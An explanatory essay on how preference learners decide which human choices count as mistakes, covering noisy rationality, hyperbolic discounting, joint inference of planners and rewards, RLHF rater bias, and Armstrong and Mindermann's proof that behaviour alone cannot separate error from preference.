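# Deciding which human choices count as mistakes when learning preferences

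## What it means to call a choice a mistake

Preference learning is the attempt to work out what people want from what they choose, compare or say. Economists do it with purchases, and engineers of artificial intelligence (AI) do it with demonstrations of a task and people's ratings of a system's answers. A preference learner, meaning any system or method of this sort, needs an error model, which is an account of how choices can depart from what the chooser wants. An error model that allows no departures treats everything a person does as wanted, including slips of the hand, while one that allows any departure makes it impossible to infer what a person wants from what they do. Usable methods fall somewhere between these extremes, and their error models determine which choices they discount as mistakes.

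A woman may say each morning that she will stop smoking, then smoke each evening. Her situation is common. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues estimate from a national survey that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half had tried within the year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded.

At least four explanations fit her behavior. She may be ignorant of how dangerous smoking is, so her morning resolve rests only on the expense, which by evening no longer seems reason enough. She may be biased towards the present, giving more weight to a cigarette within reach than she did at breakfast, when both the pleasure and the illness lay in the future. She may act from weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia, lighting the cigarette while judging that it would be best not to, though philosophers disagree about how, or whether,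 this can happen. Or she may simply prefer smoking and make the morning announcement to please her family.

A diary of her evenings would read the same in all four cases, but an assistant that did her shopping would have to treat them differently. Depending on the case, it might tell her about the risk, leave cigarettes off the order, or buy another carton.

### How a preference learner works

The oldest method comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to base the theory of consumer choice on choices alone, without unobservable mental states. The resulting approach, revealed preference theory, requires choices to be consistent. As *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the philosophy of economics, explains, a person who chooses x when y is also available must never choose only y from any set that contains both. If her choices meet this condition, called the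 weak axiom of revealed preference, a theorem guarantees that there is a complete and consistent ranking of the options, and that she always acts as if she were picking the highest-ranked one available. On the strict version of the theory, that ranking is her preference, so the woman who smokes every evening prefers to smoke, whatever she says in the morning.

Few people hold the strict version without qualification. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes a research programme for deriving rankings from choice data from two theses, one that economists should admit no other evidence and the other that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never followed Samuelson in defining preference by choice. The main objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. In Beck's example,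 Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Defenders can reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics and need not match ordinary usage. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* answers that economists themselves cannot work with the technical term, because they must mention what investors believed to explain why shares in private prisons rose when Donald Trump was elected.

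Computer scientists have studied the same problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to recover a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much a person wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been best, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for the best behaviour. Taken literally, the assumption of optimality means that one careless step is enough to rule out the true reward function.

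A third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements. People see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, which is a learned reward function, to predict the picks, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces both this method and inverse reinforcement learning back to the tradition of revealed preference, which they amend by allowing that people may make mistakes.

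The usual form of the amendment is noisy rationality, or "Boltzmann rationality" after a formula in physics. People choose better options more often, with only random slips. If V(a) is the value of an action a to the person, the probability of a is proportional to the exponential of that value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably a person chooses the option she values most. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Suppose an evening without cigarettes is worth 2 to the woman, an evening with them is worth 1, and β is 1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so she abstains with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, and smokes on the other 27% of evenings. With β at 3 she would smoke on about 5%. For a given β, only the gap between the two values matters, and for comparisons of two answers the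 formula reduces to a logistic curve in that gap.

### When a systematic error passes for noise

A learner uses the formula in reverse to infer preferences from choices. Suppose the woman does want to stop smoking, but something about evenings makes her give in, and she smokes on 27 evenings out of 30. The learner, with β at 1, weighs two hypotheses, that abstaining is worth one unit more to her or that smoking is. Each evening she smokes multiplies the odds in favour of smoking by 2.72, and each evening she abstains divides them by the same amount. After the month, the odds are about 26 billion to one that she prefers to smoke. A lower β weakens this conclusion but doesn't reverse it, and even at 0.1 the odds are 11 to one. As long as β is positive, the learner must conclude that the option she takes more than half the time is the better one for her. Random slips cancel out over many evenings,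 but the learner grows more likely to mistake an error that always points the same way for a preference.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, raise the problem with a similar case, a daily smoker who wishes to quit, and add that a model may predict such a person well and still miss what they value. In one of their examples, a simulated diner ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random noise infers that the diner likes doughnuts. Given the same choices, their own model, which also allows for temptation at close range, slightly favors the café, with a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers it.

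How much damage the mistake does depends on the setting. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in small artificial decision problems, because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward function. A learner that assumed these people were noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. For example, one simulated walker is too short-sighted to see a large reward further away, so it heads for a small one nearby, and the learner concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias did much better, even if it got the strength wrong.

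Language models show the effect too. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) took questions that tend to trigger known biases and paired each right answer with the answer the bias suggests. They marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training on these labels, the model gave right answers 42.4% of the time. Afterwards, with β fixed in the usual way, it gave them 1.8% of the time, although a quarter of the labels still marked the right answer as preferred. When the labels split evenly, so that the errors had no consistent direction, the model gave right answers 47.9% of the time after the same procedure. The researchers generated these labels themselves, and real raters' biases may be less consistent. Still, the contrast agrees with the argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that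 neural networks are often little affected by random errors in their labels but learn errors that have a consistent direction.

A learner's mistakes about which options a person had can be just as harmful. If the shop had run out of nicotine gum, the woman's purchase of cigarettes is little evidence of her view of gum, but a learner that assumes gum was in stock will conclude that she rejected it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the learner mistakes a person's choice for the worst one possible under the true reward function, and so moves strongly towards the opposite reward function.

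An error model does not have to be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) identify assumptions they consider reasonable under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model of the person. But they also prove that an adversary could construct small biases in behaviour that produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

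### Planner, reward function and policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply a compact vocabulary for all this. A policy, written π, is the full pattern of what a person does in each situation. The reward function is R. The planner, written p, is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The three fit together as

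p(R) = π

An observer sees at most a person's policy π, and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. Assuming noisy rationality fixes p in advance, so only R is left to infer.

Suppose the reward function R₁ ranks stopping above smoking, and R₂ ranks smoking above stopping. If the woman prefers to smoke, she has R₂ and a sound planner. In the other three explanations, she has R₁ and a planner that relies on a false belief about the risk, overweights the present, or fails to act on her judgement. All four pairs produce the same π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this difficulty is general, and they use the term "normative assumption" for a premise that favours one pair over another with the same behaviour.

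### Causal assumptions and prior standards

A premise about error can be a causal assumption or a prior standard, and a single word such as "bias" often covers both. A causal assumption describes how minds produce behaviour, and experiments can count against it. A prior standard is a test of correct choice that someone brings to the data rather than derives from it.

Hyperbolic discounting shows the difference. In Evans and colleagues' version, a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. This person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and so changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives. Whether people discount in this way is a causal question. Even if they do, the formula doesn't settle whether the mistake is taking the $100 on the thirtieth day or planning, a month earlier, to wait. Anyone who calls the change of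 mind a bias is judging it by a standard, in this case one that favours the long-term view.

Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019) use both sorts of premise in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*. From a field experiment, they estimate that smokers on average overweight the present and only partly realise it, which is a causal finding. They also estimate that smokers' choices cost them $400 a week "under their own long-run preferences". That figure depends on the further premise that the long-run preferences are the ones that should count, and a calculation based on what smokers want in the evening could give a quite different result.

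The standard for calling a choice a mistake is easy to overlook in a simulation. Chan and colleagues call a person irrational if, for at least one reward function, the person's planner produces a policy with lower expected value than the best available policy. They calculate expected value with the artificial environment's discount rate, so a simulated person who cares less about the future than that rate implies is irrational by construction. This is harmless when the experimenters decide what their subjects want, but real smokers have no predetermined discount rate against which to judge their choices.

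Prior standards are of at least four kinds.

Under a standard of accuracy, a choice is a mistake when it rests on a false belief. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He does not know that he could still elope with her, so his choice does not mean that he prefers death to eloping. By this standard, the evening smoker makes a mistake if she misjudges the risk, but not otherwise.

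A standard of consistency requires choices to obey certain axioms, whatever the choices are about. One axiom is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. The classic defence is the money pump. A person whose preferences run in a circle will pay a small fee for each swap around it, and will end up where they started with less money. The smoker could lose money in a similar way if she paid a neighbour each morning to take her cigarettes and each evening to return them. Consistency alone does not settle which of the two payments was the mistake. Inconsistency can also be hard to establish, because an apparent conflict disappears once the options are described more finely. A cigarette planned at breakfast and a cigarette within reach at nine may count as different things, in which case she has not contradicted herself. The philosopher John Broome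 would prevent this by treating outcomes as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other, but that rule already contains a view about what is reasonable to want.

Under a standard of endorsement, a choice is a mistake if the person would disown it on reflection. Her considered judgement in the morning therefore overrides her choice in the evening. Anyone who applies this standard has to say which judgements count as considered. One option is to count the judgements she makes when calm, but she may also be calm in the evening.

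Under a standard of substance, some things are worth wanting and others are not, whatever the person believes or endorses. Derek Parfit imagined someone who does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. His preferences seem irrational even though they might be consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related complaint that expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Of the four standards, only substance can count smoking as a mistake for someone who knows the risks, chooses consistently and stands by her habit on reflection.

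In practice people mix these standards. "What she would endorse if she knew the facts" combines endorsement with accuracy. Horter and colleagues propose lowering β wherever a second language model detects a bias in the chosen answer. They concede that this risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found them less rational. The psychologists who ran those experiments also needed a standard. In one famous case, most people say it is more likely that a woman named Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Consistency is enough to call that answer a mistake, since no fact about Linda could make it right, but it would not be enough to call the cigarette a mistake.

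## Inferring preferences and errors together

Many cognitive scientists and engineers treat the evening cigarette as behaviour to be explained. If something about evenings makes the woman give in, some mechanism must cause this, and a preference learner with a good description of that mechanism could allow for it. On this view, an error model is a psychological model of how people plan, including their flaws. The learner uses it to estimate the flaws and the reward function together from the same choices. Evans and colleagues gave an early statement of this view in the 2016 work that contains the doughnut example.

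### Naive and sophisticated planners

The main flaw they model is hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its amount, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. The change of mind over $100 and $110 arises when k is 1 and the steps are days. Today, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2, or 55, so the person prefers $100 now. With both sums thirty days further off, the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, so the person prefers the larger sum. The preference switches when the $100 is nine days away and each sum is worth exactly 10. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every day of waiting, so the ratio between the two values stays the same at any distance and the person never switches.

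A person's choices depend both on the formula and on whether she foresees her change of mind. A naive planner assumes her future self will weigh things as she does now, while a sophisticated planner predicts her later choices correctly. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. With invented numbers, suppose a doughnut is worth 6, lunch at the café is worth 10, and k is 1.

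| Destination | Steps away | Full value | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 4 | 6 | 1.20 |
| Farther doughnut shop, on the short route to the café | 5 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Café by the short route | 6 | 10 | 1.43 |
| Café by the long route | 7 | 10 | 1.25 |

Alice, the naive planner, sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the farther doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café, one step on, is worth only 5, so she goes in. Beth, the sophisticated planner, foresees that she would stop for a doughnut on the short route, so she takes the long one. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, since she would end up eating a doughnut anyway. If the café were worth 13 on arrival, she could take the short route and still reach it, because at the shop door the café would be worth 6.5, more than the doughnut.

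Alice ends up with a doughnut, but her walk is evidence that she likes the café better. Someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop. With the other numbers fixed, a naive planner takes Alice's route only if the café is worth between 8.4 and 12. If it is worth less, the planner heads for the nearer doughnut shop from the start, and if it is worth more, she walks past the doughnuts on her way to the café.

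### The joint posterior

People also act on false beliefs, so the model gives each diner a set of probabilities about the world, such as the chance that a shop is open, which the diner updates on seeing more of the street. Five things then describe a diner: those beliefs, the reward function, the discount rate k, the amount of random noise, and a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). If θ stands for all five and a for the observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

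P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the probability assigned to a diner described by θ before observing them, and P(a | θ) is the probability that such a diner would act as observed. Evans and colleagues' program scores every diner in a grid of possibilities. Their P(θ) is uniform over a bounded range for each component of θ.

The five components share one distribution, so evidence for one explanation of a choice can make another less likely. Suppose Beth's long route passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If she was confident it was open, her walk suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence about whether she does.

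In joint inference, researchers infer both the planner p and the reward function R, whereas noisy rationality fixes p in advance. However, they still choose which planners are possible and how probable each one is before seeing the data, and the result depends on those choices. For example, when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choice, the probability that the twice-tempted diner prefers the café rose above 0.59.

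### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no known reward function to check their model against, so they compared it with human judgement. They assumed that people are good at understanding one another in simple, familiar situations.

In their first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's walk or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. But they had already seen the diner make two trips that suggested she liked the café, and they knew that she had the facts right. The experiment therefore tests whether people recognise temptation once they know the preference, which is easier than working out the preference from choices that temptation may have affected.

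The second experiment removed that help and had people explain the walks in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. Nearly all of their explanations fell into categories that the model can represent, and the three most plausible were the same for people and the model. However, both rankings placed temptation below false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, and ordinary tastes, such as her liking the farther branch better. Temptation ranks low in the model because it explains the walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, like the one from 8.4 to 12 above.

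In the third experiment, 50 people judged the diner who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Compared with the model's 0.59, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, with a reported 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points. That interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each subject gave one yes-or-no answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% interval is closer to plus or minus 14. The answers still count against the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since under that rule almost everyone should have said doughnuts.

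Evans and colleagues rightly list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work. Agreement between a model and a group of bystanders shows that both explain the diner's choices in the same way, but that explanation could be wrong. The bystanders may also have relied on their own views about lunch, since people who see a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café on a map already have an idea of which one diners tend to regret.

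### Learning the flaw from data

A researcher who lists the possible human biases in advance may leave out the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, an error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. A learner that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

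Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy, hoping it would learn whatever flaws the demonstrator had. Behaviour alone does not determine both p and R, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Even then, a perfect planner who pursues R behaves exactly like a planner who wants the opposite and always does the worst thing for it. To rule out the second, they tried two further assumptions separately. One was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which they built in by training the network to imitate an optimal planner before showing it the demonstrations. The other was that the researchers already know the reward function for some of the tasks.

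They tested the method on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator in small mazes. Some were naive or sophisticated discounters, some were short-sighted, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them. Half also chose noisily. They scored the method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function.

| Treatment of the planner | Average score |
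|---|---|
| Assume that it is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn it, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn it, with neither aid | 2.6% |

Without either aid (last row), the network recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrators wanted, yet it was better at predicting what they would do. For a demonstrator that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves in mazes with new walls, while the version that started from an optimal planner predicted 63.6%. Psychological models are usually judged by how well they predict behavior, and judging these two that way would have meant choosing the wrong one.

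Learning the planner also introduced error, because a neural network plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with a nearly exact planner, the score for a demonstrator who planned perfectly rose from about 87% to 98.1%. But the same planner scored only 8.7% on a noisily rational demonstrator. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, designers will need a compromise between learning biases and specifying them by hand.

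The extra assumptions are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Assuming that people are close to optimal means counting as little of their behaviour as possible as error. This is sensible for someone crossing a room, but it implies that a woman who smokes on 27 evenings out of 30 likes smoking. Knowing the reward function for some tasks avoids that conclusion, but only if somebody has already used another method to work out what she wants in those tasks.

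### What a correct error model is worth

Chan and colleagues found that a wrong error model does damage, but they were surprised to find that a learner can also infer more from a flawed person it models correctly than from a rational one. In their simulation of a driver merging between two cars, a driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so the learner gets almost no information about how much she cares. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little to her, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot.

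A learner that considers all four candidate reward functions equally likely has a log loss (a standard measure of remaining uncertainty) of 1.386. After watching the driver with the longer horizon, the learner's loss was 1.383. After watching the short-sighted driver, it was 0.690, which is about the loss of a learner that has narrowed the candidates down to two.

Noise in a person's choices can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, however small the difference. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when it is better by one unit and 95% of the time when it is better by three, so how often she chooses it shows how strongly she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems an observer can infer the reward function completely from a noisily rational policy but learn nothing about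 it from a perfectly rational one.

To benefit from a flaw in this way, though, the learner needs a precise model of it, and a model of roughly the right kind is not enough. Chan and colleagues also explain why questionnaires could not have replaced their simulations. An experimenter could ask real people to report their reward functions, but would need a theory of how biases affect the reports. With the wrong theory, the experimenter would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". So the case for joint inference rests largely on simulated people, whose reward functions are known because the researchers specified them.

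### Error models for human feedback

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to people who rate the behaviour of AI systems. They argue that raters' preferences also depend on how capable they believe the system is. Suppose one clip shows a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car will drive flawlessly prefers the cliff road, while one with the same reward function but less confidence in the car prefers the inland road. Their model keeps the formula for noisy rationality but computes the value of each action as if the car will afterwards drive as well as the rater believes it can.

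To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed one group of people a video of a car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but either quickly or cautiously. After filtering for attention, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the no-video group. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The experiment is modest evidence that beliefs about a system affect ratings of it.

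Dandekar and colleagues separate the causal question from the question of what raters should believe. On the second, they say raters should hold whatever beliefs lead, after training, to the system that does best by the raters' true reward function. In a simulation with four levels of system clumsiness, correct beliefs about the clumsiness led to the best results at three levels. At the fourth, a simulated rater who thought the system was flawless got better results than one who knew how clumsy it was. This kind of standard corrects people's beliefs about the means without changing their ends, but only someone who already has the true reward function can apply it.

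The proposal by Horter and colleagues to lower β for suspect answers corrects the ratings themselves. The language model that acts as judge estimates the probability D that a bias lies behind the chosen answer, and β for that comparison becomes

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and c sets how sharply β falls beyond it. An answer that looks sound gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0. With β varying in this way, a minority of labels can win, provided that the majority's labels are suspect enough. If three labels in four favour the biased answer, the right answer comes out ahead only when each biased label has less than a third of the weight of a sound one. β never becomes negative, so a suspect label loses influence without turning into a vote for the other side.

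This method raised the model's accuracy from 42.4% before training to 67.6%, using the same labels that had ruined the model under a fixed β. The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for types the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for types on which it was close to guessing.

Horter and colleagues, not the judge, supplied the standard. They took the right answers from the datasets, set t and c to separate right answers from biased ones, and corrected one of their judges with twenty marked examples of each bias. Nobody should object to this for the Linda problem. But one of the datasets treats attention to sunk costs as a fallacy, and someone who finishes a dull book because she has read half of it might answer that she cares about finishing what she starts.

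Collecting more ratings would not remove a flaw in the error model. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem, in which a learner uses an imperfect model to infer what it cannot observe. Their bound on the error of the inferred reward has one part that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on the model's accuracy and remains. They do not study human bias, but the same reasoning applies to it.

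### An experiment with assigned preferences

Experimenters can get around the lack of known preferences by assigning preferences to a language model. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave three language models 23 profiles with definite priorities. One profile's only priority is the player's own payoff, another's is the environment, and others mix these with concern for a partner or for equality. The models then played three games, in which players pay into a common fund, contribute to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a shared resource.

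The researchers used the moves to estimate the players' preferences together with five possible flaws: imprecise choice, discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move, and occasional random lapses. A small contribution to the common fund could mean that a player cares little about its partner, plans badly, or discounts later benefits. The prior probabilities favoured explanations in which players had few of these flaws.

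Overall, the estimates correlated strongly with the assigned priorities (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game). They clearly identified extreme profiles but barely distinguished intermediate ones. The average estimated weight on material payoffs was 0.47 when the profile assigned them one third and 0.48 when it assigned them one half. Accuracy also depended on the game. For the profile that put all its weight on the environment, the estimated weight averaged 0.98 in the game of shared loss and 0.42 in the game of shared resources.

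A language model may not act on the preference it was assigned. When Abels and colleagues held the preferences at their assigned values and fitted only the flaws, they predicted new choices less well than when they fitted both. The language models may not have fully adopted their instructions, or they may have done so and the estimated preferences could reflect some flaw missing from the list of five. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint fitting does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

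They ran into the same problem when they gave the models no profile at all. In simple one-off choices between allocations, the models seemed to value a partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they seemed to give it almost no weight. Poor planning cannot be the whole explanation, because the mismatch with observed play persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. Deciding what these models "really" prefer would require deciding which of the two settings counts.

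### Deriving the planner from the costs of thinking

All of these error models contain a list of flaws, and somebody chose the list. Resource rationality is an attempt to do without one. It is the hypothesis that people make the best use they can of limited time, attention and memory, so that many biases are shortcuts that save more effort than they cost in accuracy. Shah and colleagues mention this explanation of biases, and Horter and colleagues likewise describe biases as trading accuracy for speed. In its simplest form, a person uses the mental procedure h that maximises

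expected reward from using h − cost of using h

Suppose the smoker decides to buy nicotine gum and finds two brands on the shelf. Comparing the labels would improve her choice by 0.5 units on average. If the effort of comparing is a loss of 0.2 units to her, she reads them, and if it is a loss of 0.8, she takes the nearest packet. This explains her choice without assuming a bias towards near packets. Experiments can also test the hypothesis. For example, it predicts that she will compare more carefully when more is at stake and less carefully when she is in a hurry.

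But the learner also has to estimate how much effort it takes her to decide. If it sees her take the nearest packet, it can conclude that comparing is hard for her, or that she doesn't much care which gum she gets. If it can assume any level of effort, it can explain almost any choice as the best use of limited resources, and the reward function is as uncertain as before. Independent measurements, such as how long she takes to decide or what she would pay to avoid deciding, could narrow the range by providing evidence of what caused her choice.

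The environment raises a harder problem, because a procedure's expected reward depends on the situations in which a person uses it. A habit of taking whatever is within reach might serve someone well over a life in which things often run out, but badly in a house where the cupboards are always full. Whether the habit counts as a mistake therefore depends on whether we average its reward over the person's whole life or only over evenings in the house, and we can't determine from data on the person's choices which average to use.

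Even if we know her environment and how much effort thinking takes, resource rationality can explain why she took the nearest packet but not whether an assistant should treat that choice as her preference. It was the best she could do with the effort she had available, but with more time she would have chosen differently. Horter and colleagues favor the choice she would make after more deliberation, arguing that a language model is not short of time as people are. This means judging her choices by what she would endorse on reflection, a standard that does not follow from the fact that thinking takes effort.

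The same mathematical model can be interpreted as describing a mistake or a preference. Shah and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both simulate someone who plans only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues attribute this to limited computation, so the person never notices the larger reward further off and misses something she wants. Chan and colleagues describe the person as caring equally about everything within those few steps and not at all about anything beyond them. Taken at face value, this means she has what she wants, although Chan and colleagues still call her irrational.

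### The choice of undiscounted reward

Evans and colleagues' model has the same ambiguity. They treat the diner's undiscounted reward (10 for the café and 6 for the doughnut in the example above) as the preference and assign the discounting to the planner. Experiments can estimate k and tell naive planners from sophisticated ones, but they cannot show that the discounting is an error.

Beth's detour shows that she values the options differently at the start of the walk than she would at the shop door, since she goes out of her way to avoid her own later choice. It does not show that either valuation is undiscounted. She chose the long route because it was worth 1.25 to her at the start, more than the alternatives, and all of these values are discounted.

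A diner can choose the lunch with the lower undiscounted value without being tempted or changing her mind. If the café is 20 steps away, a doughnut shop is 5 steps away, and the other branch is closed, then at the start the café is worth 10/21, or 0.48, and the doughnut is worth 1. The diner sets out for the doughnut, prefers it at every step, and eats it as planned, even though the café is the better choice by the undiscounted figures.

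She would have agreed with that verdict, and preferred the café, only if someone had asked her when both places were at least 17 steps further away. Under hyperbolic discounting, a fixed gap between two delays matters less as both delays grow, so the undiscounted ranking is the one she would give of lunches in the very distant future. That ranking is appealing because neither lunch gains anything from being close, but philosophers who study weakness of will disagree about whether a person's long-run view should overrule her present one.

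Joint inference could leave open which lunch the assistant should choose. The posterior contains estimates of both the reward function and her discount rate, k. If the assistant maximises the undiscounted reward, it books the café, but if it also applies her discount rate, it brings her the doughnut. More observations of her walks would make both estimates more precise, but they wouldn't determine whether the assistant should apply the discount rate.

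## Why behaviour alone cannot separate error from preference

The diner's discount rate is one case of a wider problem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of behaviour determines how to divide that behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Their proof holds even if the observer knows how the world responds to each action and knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Such an observer can already predict her perfectly, so it would learn nothing more by watching her.

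By their first theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, which is allowed because the definition of a planner doesn't require it to use R. Even perfectly predicting someone's behaviour therefore doesn't narrow down their reward function.

The theorem also has a converse, which is that any planner that can produce π will do so for some reward function. A learner that assumes the wrong planner can therefore find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, with no sign of the mistake in the data.

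### Four explanations of one cigarette

Suppose the woman smokes every evening. A simple model of her life has one situation, an evening at home, with two possible actions and rewards from −1 to 1.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What she does | What she would want an assistant to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Smokes | Cigarettes |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Smokes | No cigarettes |
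| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes | Either |
| Present-biased | 0.6 | 1 | Smokes | No cigarettes |

The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the anti-greedy planner takes the one with the lowest. The indifferent planner smokes regardless of the rewards. The present-biased planner counts later benefits at half their value, so in the evening the health gained by abstaining is worth 0.5, less than the 0.6 for a cigarette.

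Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. They fit any behaviour, because each copies the policy into either the planner or the reward function. The anti-greedy pair happens to lead to the same shopping recommendation as the present-biased one, but applied to the rest of her life, it implies that she hates everything she does. An assistant that believed it would cancel her dinner and keep her friends away.

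Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and does no harm. A more awkward ambiguity concerns the timing of rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that, even when the planner is known, behaviour fixes the rewards only up to a "shaping" term. One can add a bonus for entering each situation and a matching penalty for leaving it without changing how the person acts.

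*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the observer uses the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. If the woman smokes on 90% of evenings, smoking gets log 0.9, or −0.11, and abstaining gets log 0.1, or −2.30. A noisily rational person with these rewards and β = 1 smokes on exactly 90% of evenings. But if fear of illness is part of what holds the real woman back, these rewards misrepresent that fear as part of how much she likes each action. An experiment that made cigarettes harmless could expose the difference, because she would smoke more, while the logarithmic rewards predict no change.

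Such experiments do not resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer already has the person's policy, which includes what the person would do in each experiment.

### The cost of not knowing the reward function

No cautious policy lets the assistant do tolerably well whatever the woman wants. This follows from a result that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its regret, the value lost by not following the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible.

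For any reward function R, the best policy is the worst one under the negated reward function, −R. The assistant's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more. If cigarettes are worth 1 to the woman and their absence −1, or the other way round, then buying them risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin to decide gives an expected regret of 1 in either case, which is the lowest the assistant can guarantee.

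The bound concerns what an assistant can guarantee, so one that assigned R a much higher probability than −R could still expect to do far better. But it could not justify those probabilities without also assigning probabilities to planners, because smoking the same cigarette is evidence for R if she is greedy and for −R if she is anti-greedy.

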